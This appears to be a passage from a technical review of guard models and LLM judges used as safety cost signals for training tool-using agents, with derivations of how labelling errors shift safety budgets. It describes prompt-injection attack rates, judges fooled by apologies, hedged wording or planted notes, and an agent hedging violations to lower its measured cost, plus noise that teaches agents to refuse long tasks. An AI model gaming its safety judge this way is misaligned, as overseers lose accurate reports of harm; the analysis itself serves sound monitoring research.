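In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained TS-Guard, a guard based on a 7-billion-parameter language model. It reads the user's request, the history, the available tools and the proposed call, then rates the call safe, controversial or unsafe. They ran agents on existing safety tests and labelled individual calls, 2,193 for training and 7,188 for evaluation. They also trained the guard to report whether the request was harmful and whether the call was linked to a prompt injection, which is an instruction that an attacker plants in the prompt or in text the agent reads. They used GRPO for training and deducted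 a third of the reward for each wrong answer.

If "controversial" counts as a violation, TS-Guard's accuracy was 84.8% on AgentHarm, a test built around harmful requests, 95.0% on Agent Security Bench and 91.7% on AgentDojo (both of which involve prompt injection). The error rates, worked out from the published scores and label counts, vary much more:

| Test | False alarms (α) | Missed violations (β) |
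|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 46% | 3% |
| Agent Security Bench | 4% | 6% |
| AgentDojo | 7% | 11% |

On AgentHarm, the guard flagged nearly half of the safe calls. These errors are hard to see in the overall accuracy because most calls in that test count as unsafe.

The middle rating causes a further problem for a budget. The AgentDojo calls have only two true labels, safe and unsafe, so the published scores reveal how often the guard used each of its three ratings:

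| True label | Rated safe | Rated controversial | Rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe (868 calls) | 804 | 57 | 7 |
| Unsafe (352 calls) | 37 | 129 | 186 |

The true cost is 352 violations. The measured cost is 379 if each controversial call costs 1, 286 if it costs 0.5, the value Mou and colleagues assign to that label, and 193 if it costs 0. Depending on this value, the same guard on the same calls can overestimate the total by 8% or underestimate it by 45%. The measured cost of 379 is close to the true cost partly because 64 false alarms offset 37 missed violations, and that balance would change with a different share of unsafe calls.

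A guard may also learn to react to the wrong thing, such as a powerful tool or suspicious text somewhere in the history. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, designed their training data to prevent this. Their generator uses a language model to write a trajectory in which a designated action is the first unsafe one. It then keeps everything before that action and writes two safe continuations, one in which the agent refuses and one in which it notices the risk and continues the task safely. A fourth trajectory uses the same set of tools for a harmless task. A guard that flagged every payment tool would misclassify the harmless task, and one that flagged every injected instruction would misclassify both safe continuations.

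This makes it clear which action is to blame, but only because the generator set that in advance. The data are synthetic, and 63% of the pool is indirect prompt injection, where the attacker's instruction arrives through a tool or document.

After the first stage of training, StepGuard recognised 91.1% of unsafe examples but only 69.3% of safe ones. Zheng and colleagues then trained it with a version of GRPO that gives more weight to whichever class the guard gets wrong more often. The final figures were 86.4% and 78.4%, so the false-alarm rate α fell from 31% to 22% while the miss rate β rose from 9% to 14%. This trade is reasonable for a guard that blocks calls, because false alarms stop useful work. It is more doubtful for a cost model, because the policy is not penalised for the additional violations that the model misses.

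StepGuard was more accurate than TS-Guard on the AgentDojo calls (95.7% against 91.7%) but less accurate on the AgentHarm calls (73.8% against 76.2%). Adding 1,000 examples of harmful requests to StepGuard's training data raised its AgentHarm accuracy by 8.3 points. The AgentHarm test had 416 calls, exactly the number left after removing the 315 that Mou and colleagues had labelled controversial, so it apparently left out the hardest cases. Zheng and colleagues also tested the guards on 100 complete agent runs that people had labelled. StepGuard judged 82 correctly, flagging 12 of the 50 safe runs and missing 6 of the 50 unsafe ones, while TS-Guard judged 56 correctly.

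Both teams used their guards to intervene while an agent worked, not to train the agent. With StepGuard, the success rate of attacks in AgentDojo fell from 25.1% to 1.2%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. On AgentHarm, the score for malicious behaviour fell from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of harmless tasks also fell, from 70.9% to 52.8%.

TS-Guard sends its reasoning back to the agent, which can then revise its plan. In one test, 86.5% of attacks succeeded without the guard, 26.0% when the agent saw only the rating, and 7.0% when it also saw the explanation. A cost in a training objective includes only the rating. The agents in these tests had never trained against the guards, so the results don't show whether agents would learn to exploit them.

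### Training on comparisons of whole trajectories

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) trains language agents on a judge's verdicts. Its method, MOSAIC, lets the agent write an explicit safety check before it acts and gives it a tool for refusing. The agent attempts each task four times, and an LLM judge compares every pair of attempts and picks the safer and more appropriate one. An attempt gets 1 point for each win and 0.5 for each tie, for a total between 0 and 3. GRPO then trains the agent on these scores, along with a reward for correct formatting and a penalty for long outputs.

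Suppose one attempt at the inbox task only makes suggestions, another refuses, a third deletes five messages before stopping and a fourth deletes everything. The judge might score them 3, 2, 1 and 0. If all four had deleted hundreds of messages, the judge could still have given the same four scores, with 3 for the least destructive. Comparing four attempts in pairs takes six comparisons, each worth one point, so the group average is always 1.5 however much harm the agent does. As with any ranking, no score marks a fixed level of harm, such as zero, from which to measure a budget. GRPO also applies one score to all the text the agent wrote in a trajectory, so the score doesn't distinguish harmful steps from harmless ones.

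Agarwal and colleagues chose comparisons because a single score can give the same value to an agent that refuses immediately and one that follows a malicious instruction for several steps before stopping. In their test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, training with comparisons gave a harm score of 0.09 on AgentHarm and a refusal rate of 87% on harmful tasks, while training with a single score per trajectory gave 0.14 and 79%. The experiment supports comparisons over a single score, but it didn't include a cost for each step. Such a cost could also separate the two agents, because the one that stopped late would already have accumulated costs for its earlier unsafe actions.

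Without an absolute level, it is also hard to tell whether training has gone too far. MOSAIC halved Qwen2.5-7B's harm score, from 0.18 to 0.09. Phi-4, another small open model, started out overcautious, refusing 43% of harmless tasks. After training, it refused 19%, but its harm score rose from 0.06 to 0.09, and the success rate of attacks placed directly in the prompt from 19% to 28%. Agarwal and colleagues present this as a useful correction for an overcautious model, and it may be one. With a budget, someone would have had to decide beforehand how much additional harm was acceptable.

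The judge's verdicts also became more consistent as training went on, which the paper interprets as the judge settling on a stable boundary between safe and unsafe. Verdicts would also become more consistent if the agent had learned a style that the judge reliably prefers, so consistency is weak evidence of accuracy.

### Which signals a budget can use

| Method | Output | Usable with a budget? | Used to train an agent? |
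|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Flag on each action | Yes, as a count | Yes, in text games, with a fixed penalty |
| Chirra and colleagues | Cost of 0 or 1 per step | Yes | Yes, simulated robots and cars, under a budget |
| Low and Kumar | Probability of staying within an unknown limit | Yes, as a required share of safe trajectories | Yes, simulated robots, under a constraint |
| Mou and colleagues | One of three ratings per tool call | Yes, once "controversial" has a value | No |
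| Zheng and colleagues | Safe or unsafe per tool call | Yes, as a count | No |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Rank among four attempts | No | Yes, language agents with tools |

The methods that enforced a limit during training were used on agents in simulators, while the one that trained tool-using language agents ranked their attempts rather than enforcing a limit. A developer could combine the two approaches by adding up a guard's ratings over an episode and using the total to update the multiplier, though the total would include false alarms as well as real violations.

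The total would also measure the number of calls rather than the harm they cause. An agent that deletes 200 messages in a single call would receive a cost of 1, while an agent that deletes them one at a time would receive a cost of 200. Training on that cost would favour the single bulk deletion, which gives the user less time to notice and stop it.

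## How random labelling errors shift the safety budget

Summing a guard's flags over an episode also sums its mistakes. The easiest mistakes to analyse are random ones, which occur with the same probability whatever the agent does. Real cost models also make errors that depend on the agent's behaviour, and these cause other problems. But random errors alone are enough to make training enforce a different budget from the one the designers chose, and a few lines of algebra give the size of the difference.

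### The limit that training enforces

What follows is a derivation, not an experimental result. Suppose an episode has H steps, each with a true cost of 0 or 1, and let V be the expected number of violations per episode. With a false-alarm rate of α and a missed-violation rate of β, the H − V harmless steps produce α(H − V) false alarms on average, and the cost model catches (1 − β)V of the violations. Together these give

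measured cost = αH + (1 − α − β)V

Training keeps the measured cost at or below d, so the limit on true violations is

V ≤ (d − αH) / (1 − α − β)

provided that α + β is less than 1, which means that the model flags violations more often than harmless steps.

Suppose the email agent takes 50 steps per episode, the budget is one unauthorised deletion per episode, and the cost model misses 30% of those deletions (H = 50, d = 1, β = 0.30). The limit then depends heavily on the false-alarm rate:

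| False-alarm rate α | False alarms for a faultless agent | True violations allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.43 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 1.36 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.72 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 1.5 | None (budget unreachable) |

With few false alarms, the limit is looser than the designers intended, because missed deletions don't count towards it. The two kinds of error cancel at a false-alarm rate of about 0.006. Above that rate, the limit is stricter than intended, and at 0.03 even a faultless agent exceeds it by 0.5 in an average episode. With a step size of 0.05, the multiplier λ then rises by at least 0.025 after an average batch, and it keeps rising however well the agent behaves.

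If the budget is unreachable, the cost eventually outweighs the task reward. Girgis and colleagues keep their multipliers bounded by scaling the weights on the reward and the costs to sum to one, so the weight on the reward would fall towards zero and the agent would stop learning the task.

A language agent can often lower its measured cost by stopping earlier. Every harmless step adds the false-alarm rate α to the expected measured cost, so the training objective includes an expected penalty of λα for each one. If α is 0.03, an agent that takes only harmless steps and quits after 33 of them has an expected measured cost of 0.99, which meets the budget. Random false alarms can therefore teach an agent to give up early or refuse long tasks.

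If the budget is reachable and all episodes have the same length, the shifted limit is the only lasting harm in this idealised case. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01, each violation raises the expected measured cost by 0.69 instead of 1, but λ can compensate by settling about 1.45 times as high, whereas a fixed penalty would not adjust. The best policy is then the same as with an exact cost and a budget of 0.72.

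False-alarm rates of 1% or 2% are low for current guards. TS-Guard's lowest rate in the three tests described earlier was 4%. At that rate, 50 harmless steps would produce two false alarms, twice the budget in the example.

### Why rewards survive the same errors

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, analyse random errors in a reward. Their models solve mathematics problems with a single response, and an automatic checker awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the checker accepts a wrong answer with probability ρ₀ and rejects a correct one with probability ρ₁, then

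expected measured reward = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) × true reward

This is the cost equation for one step, with ρ₀ in place of α and ρ₁ in place of β. For a reward, the transformation doesn't change which policy is best. Suppose one policy answers 60% of problems correctly and another 50%. With ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, their measured averages are 0.52 and 0.45. The gap is smaller, so training needs more samples to detect it, but the better policy still scores higher. For a cost, the same errors can change which policies meet the budget, because d stays fixed while the measured costs change.

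Errors of this size are realistic. On 500 answers from a 7-billion-parameter model, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but rejected 52 correct ones, in one case because the model had written 0.028672 where the answer key had a fraction. An LLM judge rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones, including a response that was mostly a long string of empty answer boxes. Cai and colleagues report the judge's error rates as 16.2% and 33.6%, but these are shares of all 500 answers, whereas ρ₀ is a share of the wrong answers only. Since at least 81 answers were correct, at most 419 were wrong, so ρ₀ was at least 168/419, or about 40%, and a correction that used 33.6% would be based on too low a rate.

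### Two corrections for a noisy reward

The backward correction reverses the transformation. It replaces each measured reward with

(measured reward − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

With ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, an accepted answer gets 1.29 and a rejected one −0.14. A correct answer then averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0, as they would with a perfect checker. But when the two error rates add up to nearly 1, the correction divides by a very small number and magnifies the noise.

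The forward correction needs only ρ₁, the rate at which correct answers are rejected. It multiplies the policy update by ρ₁ (here 0.2) for an accepted answer and by ρ₁ − 1 (here −0.8) for a rejected one. These weights average zero for correct answers and −0.7 for wrong ones, so training shifts probability from wrong answers to correct ones.

With artificial errors at these rates, both corrections brought mathematics scores close to those from training on clean rewards. Uncorrected training also lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 60.7% to 50.0%. With either correction, it stayed near 61%.

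Cai and colleagues also tried the forward correction with a real rule-based checker. To estimate ρ₁ during training, they sent a random tenth of the rejected answers to a small language model for a second opinion. If the checker accepts 60 answers and rejects 40, and the second opinion overturns one of the four it reviews, the estimate is ten wrongly rejected answers out of 70 correct ones, or 14%. The method assumes that the rule-based checker almost never accepts a wrong answer. The average scores on six mathematics tests were:

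| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | LLM judge | Rule plus second opinion | With forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The correction raised the plain rule-based checker's results by 1.4 to 2.4 points. The LLM judge did worse than the rule-based checker on all four models and left Llama below its starting point.

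It is less clear why the correction helps. According to the paper, an uncorrected noisy reward biases the update, but under the paper's own assumptions the average uncorrected update has the right direction and 0.7 times the correct length. The forward weights are the measured reward minus a constant (0.8 in the example), and subtracting a constant does not change the average update. The benefit must come from how training behaves with finite batches, or from another change. The corrected runs left out GRPO's usual normalisation while the uncorrected runs used ordinary GRPO, so the comparison does not isolate the correction.

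### What GRPO's normalisation cancels

Cai and colleagues had to leave out the normalisation because it would have cancelled their correction. In the earlier GRPO example, rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 became scores of +1, +1, −1 and −1. The backward correction changes those rewards to 1.29, 1.29, −0.14 and −0.14. Their average is 0.57 and their standard deviation is 0.71, so the scores stay the same. Subtracting the group average removes any constant the correction added, and dividing by the standard deviation removes any positive factor it multiplied the rewards by.

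The same cancellation applies to costs, so using known values of α and β to correct every cost before normalising a group of equally long episodes does not change the policy update.

Normalisation does not correct individual labels, however. In a group of 16 harmless trajectories with one false alarm, the flagged trajectory gets a cost score of 3.87 and the others get −0.26, just as they would if the flagged one contained a real violation. When violations are rare, most flags are false alarms. For example, if 1% of trajectories contain a violation, and the cost model flags 5% of harmless trajectories and misses 30% of those with violations, nearly nine in ten flagged trajectories are harmless. Over many groups, the false alarms fall on all kinds of harmless behaviour and their effects largely average out, but they make each update noisier.

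### How much noise coding tolerates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much this kind of noise matters when the signal is a reward. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, with a reward equal to the share of three unit tests that a program passed. In the main experiment, they took each prompt with a fixed probability and flipped every test result for all 16 responses to it. They then scored the trained models on 90 other problems with the correct test results. Clean training reached an average of 0.890 late in the run, and the noisy runs compared with it as follows:

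| Groups flipped | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.8 | −4.3 to +2.7 |
| 10% | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |

The average loss stayed within one point at noise levels up to 20%. The intervals come from only three to six runs per setting and include a loss of nearly three points at 20% noise, so Plesner and colleagues do not claim a general tolerance threshold.

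The arithmetic of GRPO helps to explain the small losses. Flipping a whole group reverses the sign of every score in it, so if the clean score is A and a fraction p of groups is flipped, the average score is (1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A. At 20% noise the average update keeps its direction and 60% of its size, and at 50% it is zero. Actual training does not match this formula exactly, because GRPO limits the size of each update and the researchers did not corrupt the penalty for badly formatted answers.

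Whole-group flips also lowered the score less than separate flips did. At a noise rate of 10%, the best score was 0.891 with whole-group flips, 0.864 when the researchers flipped each response separately and 0.854 when they flipped each test result separately, against 0.900 for clean training. Separate flips can change the ranking within a group without reversing it. The two separate-flip settings had only two runs each, but the gap matters for safety training because a cost model usually judges each trajectory separately, so its random errors would resemble separate flips.

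Plesner and colleagues had two language models act as checkers by predicting whether programs would pass their tests, and both did worse. In one run per checker, training with a 30-billion-parameter checker peaked at 0.871. Training with a 4-billion-parameter checker peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, even though that checker's scores for the policy kept rising. The formula above doesn't apply to these errors because they were not random flips.

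None of the runs had a safety budget, but suppose one allows violations in 1% of trajectories, the policy exactly meets it, and 20% of groups have their cost labels flipped. The measured violation rate is then 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 20.6%, about twenty times the true rate. This multiplier would keep rising with noise, even at noise levels that lowered the coding model's average score by less than a point.

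### Where the shift enters under separate normalisation

*SafeDojo* (2026) combines a learned cost with an adjustable multiplier, although it trains robot arms rather than text agents. The policy takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The policy trains inside a video model that predicts what the camera would see, so this training causes no real collisions. A small network estimates the probability of touching an obstacle at each step, and the cost of a trajectory is the average of its 16 highest estimates.

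Like the method of Girgis and colleagues, it normalises reward and cost separately, in groups of 16 trajectories, and updates λ from the raw average cost. The budget is 0.2 and the step size is 0.05. A uniform error in the costs therefore affects training only through λ. If the network overestimated the cost of every trajectory by 0.1, each update would add an extra 0.005 to λ. Training lasted 20 to 100 updates, and after 80 updates λ could be 0.4 too high. In a test on one task, raising the starting value of λ from 0.2 to 0.6 reduced the share of attempts that succeeded without a collision from 58% to 26%. A gradual drift might do less harm than a high starting value, but the comparison suggests that errors of this size matter.

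An underestimate would have the opposite effect. At the checkpoint the researchers selected, the average predicted cost was 0.101, well under the budget of 0.2, and λ was falling by about 0.005 per update. If the predictions were 0.1 too low, the policy would have been at the budget and λ should have stayed level. The paper warns that meeting the budget on predicted costs does not show that the original constraint holds in deployment.

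The accuracy figures in *SafeDojo* can't rule out such an offset. The network ranked a step with contact above one without 91% to 97% of the time (the area under the ROC curve), and adding the same amount to every prediction wouldn't change the ranking. Random errors that average zero over all steps can also create an offset here, because the 16 highest estimates will include disproportionately many overestimates.

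### Correcting the budget

With known error rates, the designers can undo the shift by changing the number that training compares with the measured cost. To hold true violations to d, they should set the measured budget to

d′ = αH + (1 − α − β)d

In the email example, d′ is 0.5 + 0.69 = 1.19 with a false-alarm rate of 0.01. With a rate of 0.03, d′ is 2.17, which makes the unreachable budget reachable again. Under GRPO, the new budget should go in the multiplier update, where normalisation can't cancel it. If episodes vary in length, subtracting α from the measured cost at each step also removes the incentive to stop early.

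Setting d′ correctly requires a precise estimate of α, which is difficult to get. Suppose the true α is 0.01 and the true β is 0.30, but the developers estimate α as 0.02. They set d′ to 1.68, and training then allows 1.71 violations per episode instead of 1. Estimating β as 0.40 changes the limit only to 0.86. An error in α has 49 times the effect of an equal error in β because any safe step can produce a false alarm, but only the rare violations can be missed. By contrast, the results of the forward correction for rewards barely changed when Cai and colleagues gave it a wrong error rate.

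The same one-point error in α shifts the limit further in longer episodes. Over 500 steps, it raises the limit from 1 violation to 8.2. To keep the standard error of the limit near 0.1 violations, developers need about 5,000 labelled harmless steps for 50-step episodes and about 500,000 for 500-step episodes.

They don't have to inspect all of those steps. In 100 episodes of 50 steps with one violation each, the cost model in the example would raise about 119 flags, of which 49 would be false alarms. Checking only the flagged steps reveals the false alarms, and dividing their number by the total number of steps gives a good estimate of α because nearly all steps are harmless. Finding missed violations takes more work, because about 30 are spread over nearly 4,900 unflagged steps, but the estimate of β can be rougher. Repeating the check during training, as Cai and colleagues did with their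 second opinions, would keep both estimates up to date as the policy changes.

The check depends on the accuracy of the people or models that carry it out, and annotators in the Safe RLHF project disagreed on about a third of their safety judgements. Suppose reviewers mistake one false alarm in five for a real violation, so that they estimate α as 0.008 instead of 0.01. Over 50 steps, this error tightens the limit from 1 violation to about 0.86. Over 500 steps, the measured budget falls below the five false alarms that a faultless agent would trigger, so the budget is unreachable again.

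## Systematic errors in language models that judge safety

The corrected budget works only if the false-alarm rate α and the missed-violation rate β are the same for everything the agent does. LLM judges rarely meet this condition because their biases make both rates vary with features of the output, such as tone, length, language or topic. If a judge misses more unauthorised deletions when the agent apologises for them, its overall β depends on how often the agent apologises.

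### The same content in different words

The cleanest way to measure this kind of bias is to change an answer's wording but not its content. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) did this with four open safety classifiers and 100 answers from a public test set, half of them harmful. A language model rewrote each answer as bullet points, as a news report and as a story. When people relabelled the rewritten answers, their labels matched the originals at least 99% of the time.

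Bullet points made little difference, but stories made a large one. Each cell in this table gives the figure for the original answers, then the figure for the stories. The last column is calculated from the two error rates.

| Judge | Missed violations (β) | False alarms (α) | Answers flagged (50 were harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% | 55 → 39 |
| ShieldGemma | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% | 30 → 17 |
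| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% | 55 → 47 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% | 54 → 58 |

For three of the four judges, the missed-violation rate rose and the false-alarm rate fell, and both changes lower the measured cost. Much of this shift does not show up in overall accuracy. WildGuard's accuracy fell only from 93% to 91%, while its missed-violation rate rose from 2% to 12%. With 50 harmful answers, that is a rise from one miss to six, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain.

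*Gaming the Judge* (2026) found a similar weakness in judges of web agents, whose verdicts could change with the wording of an agent's reasoning even when its actions stayed the same. Text written to mislead a judge can do more damage, but a change of style can affect the verdict even when no one intends to mislead.

Apologies also sway judges. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 language models which of two answers was safer, or whether they tied. In one test, the answers were identical except that one began by apologising and saying that the chatbot could not respond, before responding in full, so the right verdict was a tie. Nine of the 11 judges favoured the apologetic copy, GPT-4 Turbo by a margin of up to 98 percentage points. Command R favoured the copy without the apology by 49 points, and Command R Plus called nearly every pair a tie.

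The 98-point figure comes from near-identical answers, which give a judge almost no other basis for choosing. For a more realistic test, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant compared answers from two different models and added the apology to all the answers from one of them. The apology changed that model's win rate by at most 15 points. Making the answers longer without changing their meaning changed the win rate by less than 2.5 points, although people often suspect LLM judges of favouring long answers.

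The order of the two answers mattered most in the realistic test, moving win rates by up to 29 points. This bias is easier to deal with than the effect of apologies, because the trainer chooses the order but the agent writes the apologies. The judge that Agarwal and colleagues used to train tool-using agents picked the first trajectory in about 60% of comparisons in one run. They randomised the order, so the bias added noise but favoured no trajectory on average.

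Larger judges were not reliably more robust. Answer order shifted the large Llama 3 model's verdicts by 18 points and the small one's by 4, but in the Claude 3 family the smaller model was more sensitive to order. Larger models agreed with human annotators more often, but agreement did not predict robustness either. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest that this is because a judge that only detects apologies will agree with the annotators most of the time if most of the safe answers in a labelled set contain an apology.

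All of these judges are old by now. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested newer ones on recorded agent trajectories, but they reworded the judge's written safety rules instead of the agent's text. Three annotators confirmed that each rewording kept the meaning. In the worst case, moving the exceptions to the front of the rules changed 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts, on top of those that changed when the same prompt was rerun. GPT-5.6-sol, the strongest model they tested, showed no such excess. They still rate it "fragile", mainly because 31% of its changed verdicts were in clear-cut cases. But if rewording changed no more verdicts than a rerun did, those changes look more like random error than bias.

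An agent cannot exploit this sensitivity because it cannot alter the judge's rules, but their wording still affects what the budget means. When Weng and colleagues replaced strict rules with lenient ones, for example "must not" with "should avoid", GPT-5.6-sol changed 118 of 200 verdicts, all from unsafe to safe. Verdicts should change when the rules do, but a budget of one violation per episode then permits very different behaviour under the two versions.

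### Topics and languages

Judges agree with each other more often on overt harm than on harm that depends on context. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models judge a chatbot's answers to 300 requests for regulated advice (on finance, for example) or automated decisions, and to 56 requests involving violence, crime and similar harms. In English, the judges' safety verdicts matched 92% of the time on the overt harms and 74% on the advice.

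The second figure is about what chance would produce. Two judges that each randomly called 85% of answers safe would agree on 0.85² + 0.15², or about 74.5%, of them. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement, the six judges scored 0.60 on the overt harms and −0.04 on the advice.

Part of the disagreement is over what "safe" means. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the advice as unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give advice in regulated fields, while the other judges passed most of it. The study had no human labels, so it measures consistency and cannot show which judge was right. The good result on overt harms may overstate how well the judges recognise harmful answers. The chatbot refused most of those requests, and refusals are easier to recognise than harmful answers. The judges agreed most strongly (0.90) on whether an answer was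 a refusal.

A judge can also give the same answer different verdicts in different languages. Vishnubhotla and colleagues translated everything into five languages, and Claude Haiku 4.5's safety verdicts on the advice matched across languages 80% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated one Hindi translation unsafe because it lacked a warning, but passed the English original, which lacked the same warning. In the cases the team read closely, Gemini detected what an answer contained more reliably than what it left out. A judge with that weakness would do badly on Yue's inbox, where the deletions were violations because she had not approved them.

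### Judging an agent's actions

Government AI safety bodies from several countries jointly tested language models as judges of tool-using agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Human annotators disagreed with the larger of two judges on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and with the smaller on 23% to 41%. For instance, some agents began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. Annotators failed these agents for starting the task, while some judges passed them because they had not finished it.

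Both judges were too lenient in most languages and too strict in Mandarin. A single budget would therefore restrict an agent less in most languages than in Mandarin. Annotators also disagreed on borderline cases in the tasks, so not every mismatch is the judge's error.

Judges do better when they are told exactly what to look for. *AgentCIScope* (2026) gave its judge a list of the personal details that each task protected. In 92% of 50 tasks, the judge agreed with human annotators on whether a leak had occurred, and it agreed with them on 95.5% of 157 individual details. In *CI-Work* (2026), another test of data leaks, the judge matched the human consensus 88% of the time. Most of its errors were missed cases of subtle use of sensitive information, and the paper treats its measured leakage as a lower bound. Even a fairly accurate judge can therefore have a β that depends on how openly the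 agent leaks.

A judge that reads only the request and the agent's final reply cannot detect a violation that leaves the reply unchanged. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated a customer-support desk where a scripted agent handled every refund correctly, then inserted a single fault into copies of its runs, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. Four of the six types of fault left the final reply unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter judge that read only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often.

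When Mohammadi showed the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 of those faulty runs and none of 100 correct ones. An 8-billion-parameter model with the same instructions caught 99% of all faults, but it also flagged every correct run. A low missed-violation rate therefore doesn't show that a judge is reliable unless its false-alarm rate is also low.

Letting a judge gather its own evidence does not remove bias. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four judges access to the files, databases or code that an agent had worked on and asked whether the agent had completed its task, not whether it had acted safely. They then added a false note saying that a domain expert had reached the opposite verdict. In the worst case, the note overturned 40% of the verdicts that the judge had got right without it.

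In most reversals by two Claude models (67% for one and 75% for the other), the judge investigated, reached the correct conclusion and then deferred to the note. A note placed among the agent's own messages had roughly half the effect of one in the judge's instructions. The smaller effect is more relevant to training, since the agent writes those messages.

### Why juries help only partly

Developers can ask several judges and take a majority vote, which works well if the judges make different mistakes. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as

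k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them worth 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, for an effective number of 3.5, and using different model families, prompts or training seeds did not eliminate the shared errors.

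Adding more judges of the same kind would not help much. As k grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so a panel of any size would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent judges at a correlation of 0.39, and fewer than 4.9 at 0.21.

Safety judges also share errors, as those two panels did on other tasks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels on chatbots' answers to harmful requests. One judge was right on 54% of a balanced sample, but on only 17% of the answers that the other three had all misjudged.

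Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had more success when they chose jurors for their biases. Their best jury combined three models, including one that favoured the first answer and one that favoured the second, so those biases partly cancelled. The jury was more robust than most single judges, but apologies and the order of the answers still affected it. Judges with opposing biases about apologies are hard to find, because nearly all those tested leaned the same way.

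### An error rate that moves with the policy

Bias does more damage to a budget than random noise because a biased judge's average error changes with the agent's behaviour. If c is the true cost of an output and ĉ is the judge's estimate, the gap between true and measured cost under a policy π is

gap(π) = E_π[c − ĉ]

where E_π is the average over the outputs that the policy produces. The judge can make exactly the same error on every given output as before, and the gap will still change if the policy produces a different mix of outputs.

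Suppose a judge misses 3% of violations that the agent describes plainly and 27% of those it describes in hedged language, such as "it seemed reasonable to tidy up some older messages". These rates are invented, but the difference of 24 points matches the largest rise that Eiras and colleagues measured when they changed only the style of the answers. If the agent hedges 10% of its violations, the overall missed-violation rate is

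0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 27% = 5.4%

and if it hedges 80% of them, the rate is

0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 27% = 22.2%

If we ignore false alarms, developers who measured β at 5.4% and wanted to allow one violation per episode would set the measured budget to 0.946. Once the agent hedges 80% of its violations, the judge catches only 77.8% of all violations, so the same budget allows 0.946/0.778 = 1.22 per episode. If the judge missed 5.4% of violations at random, the correction would stay valid whatever style the agent used.

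If the agent commits one violation per episode throughout training but hedges more over time, its measured cost falls from 0.946 to 0.778. In the training log, this would look like progress, and the multiplier λ goes down.

As with random errors, changes in the false-alarm rate can matter even more. Suppose the judge also flags 2% of harmless steps in plain style and 1% of those in hedged style. Suppose too that episodes last 50 steps and that the agent hedges harmless steps as often as violations. When the agent hedges 10% of its steps, the false-alarm rate α is 1.9% and the corrected budget is 1.88. When it hedges 80%, α falls to 1.2%, and the same budget allows 1.67 violations per episode.

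A biased judge also rewards the agent for changing its style. Under random errors, every violation carries the same expected penalty of 0.946λ. Under the biased judge, the expected penalty is 0.97λ for a plain violation and 0.73λ for a hedged one, so hedging lowers the penalty by 0.24λ without reducing the harm. Raising the multiplier increases the penalty for violations, but also the reward for hedging, in the same proportion. The mix of styles can also change for reasons unrelated to the judge, such as new tasks or a different system prompt.

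### What a fixed test set can show

Accuracy on a fixed test set measures the judge's performance only on that set's mix of outputs. More data from the same mix makes the estimate more precise but doesn't make it apply to a different mix. With 1,000 labelled violations from the earlier policy, developers would know the 5.4% rate with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. The shift to 22.2% is more than 20 times that standard error.

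The HarmBench classifier's accuracy varies widely between test sets. It was right on 83% of the original answers in the study by Eiras and colleagues. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, it was near chance, right on 45% of one chatbot's answers to plain harmful requests and 58% of another's. Annotators in that second study labelled only answers that a different judge had already flagged, which left out most of the easy refusals, so its figures don't describe accuracy on ordinary output.

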